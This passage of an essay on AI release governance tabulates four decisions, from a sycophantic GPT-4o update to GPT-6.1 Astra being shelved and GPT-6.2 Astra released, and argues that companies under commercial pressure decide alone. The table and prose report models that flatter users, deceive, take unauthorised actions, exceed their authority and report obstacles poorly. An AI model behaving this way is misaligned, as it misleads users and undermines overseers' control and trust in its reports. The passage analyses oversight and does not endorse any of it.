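| Decision | What caution would give up | Evidence of harm | Rule in place beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | An update that test users liked | Testers' impressions | None for sycophancy | Released, then withdrawn |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Ground to competitors | A general risk with no agreed measure | A pledge to pause | Pledge dropped |
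| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A more persistent agent | Tests of deception and unauthorised actions | Bad behaviour can block a release | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | A new flagship | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, worse at reporting obstacles | Bad behaviour can block a release | Released |

OpenAI had no measurement of the harm when it released the GPT-4o update, and it had one when it shelved GPT-6.1. This is what we would expect if a harm has to be measured to count against a measured gain. But by September 2026 OpenAI had also been through the GPT-4o affair and the attack on Hugging Face, and an agent that exceeds its authority can do more damage than a chatbot that flatters users. Any of these could have made the company more cautious, even without test scores.

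The rules are also more similar than they look. OpenAI adopted the rule that bad behaviour can block a release in response to the GPT-4o failure, and applied it, or something like it, to GPT-6.1. It has never published the score a model needs for release, so it can decide after each set of tests whether a result is good enough. Anthropic's original pledge was firmer, but the company abandoned it. A threshold set in advance protects a safety budget only if the people under commercial pressure can't easily change it.

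That makes it important to know who could stop a release. The GPT-4o testers could report that something felt off, but they couldn't block the launch. For GPT-6.1, the head of safety systems explained the decision publicly, which suggests that the safety team had more influence by then, although it is unclear from the reports who made the final decision. The British institute could test GPT-6 Astra, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it could have blocked the release. In all four cases, the company that would lose money by being cautious seems to have made the decision itself.
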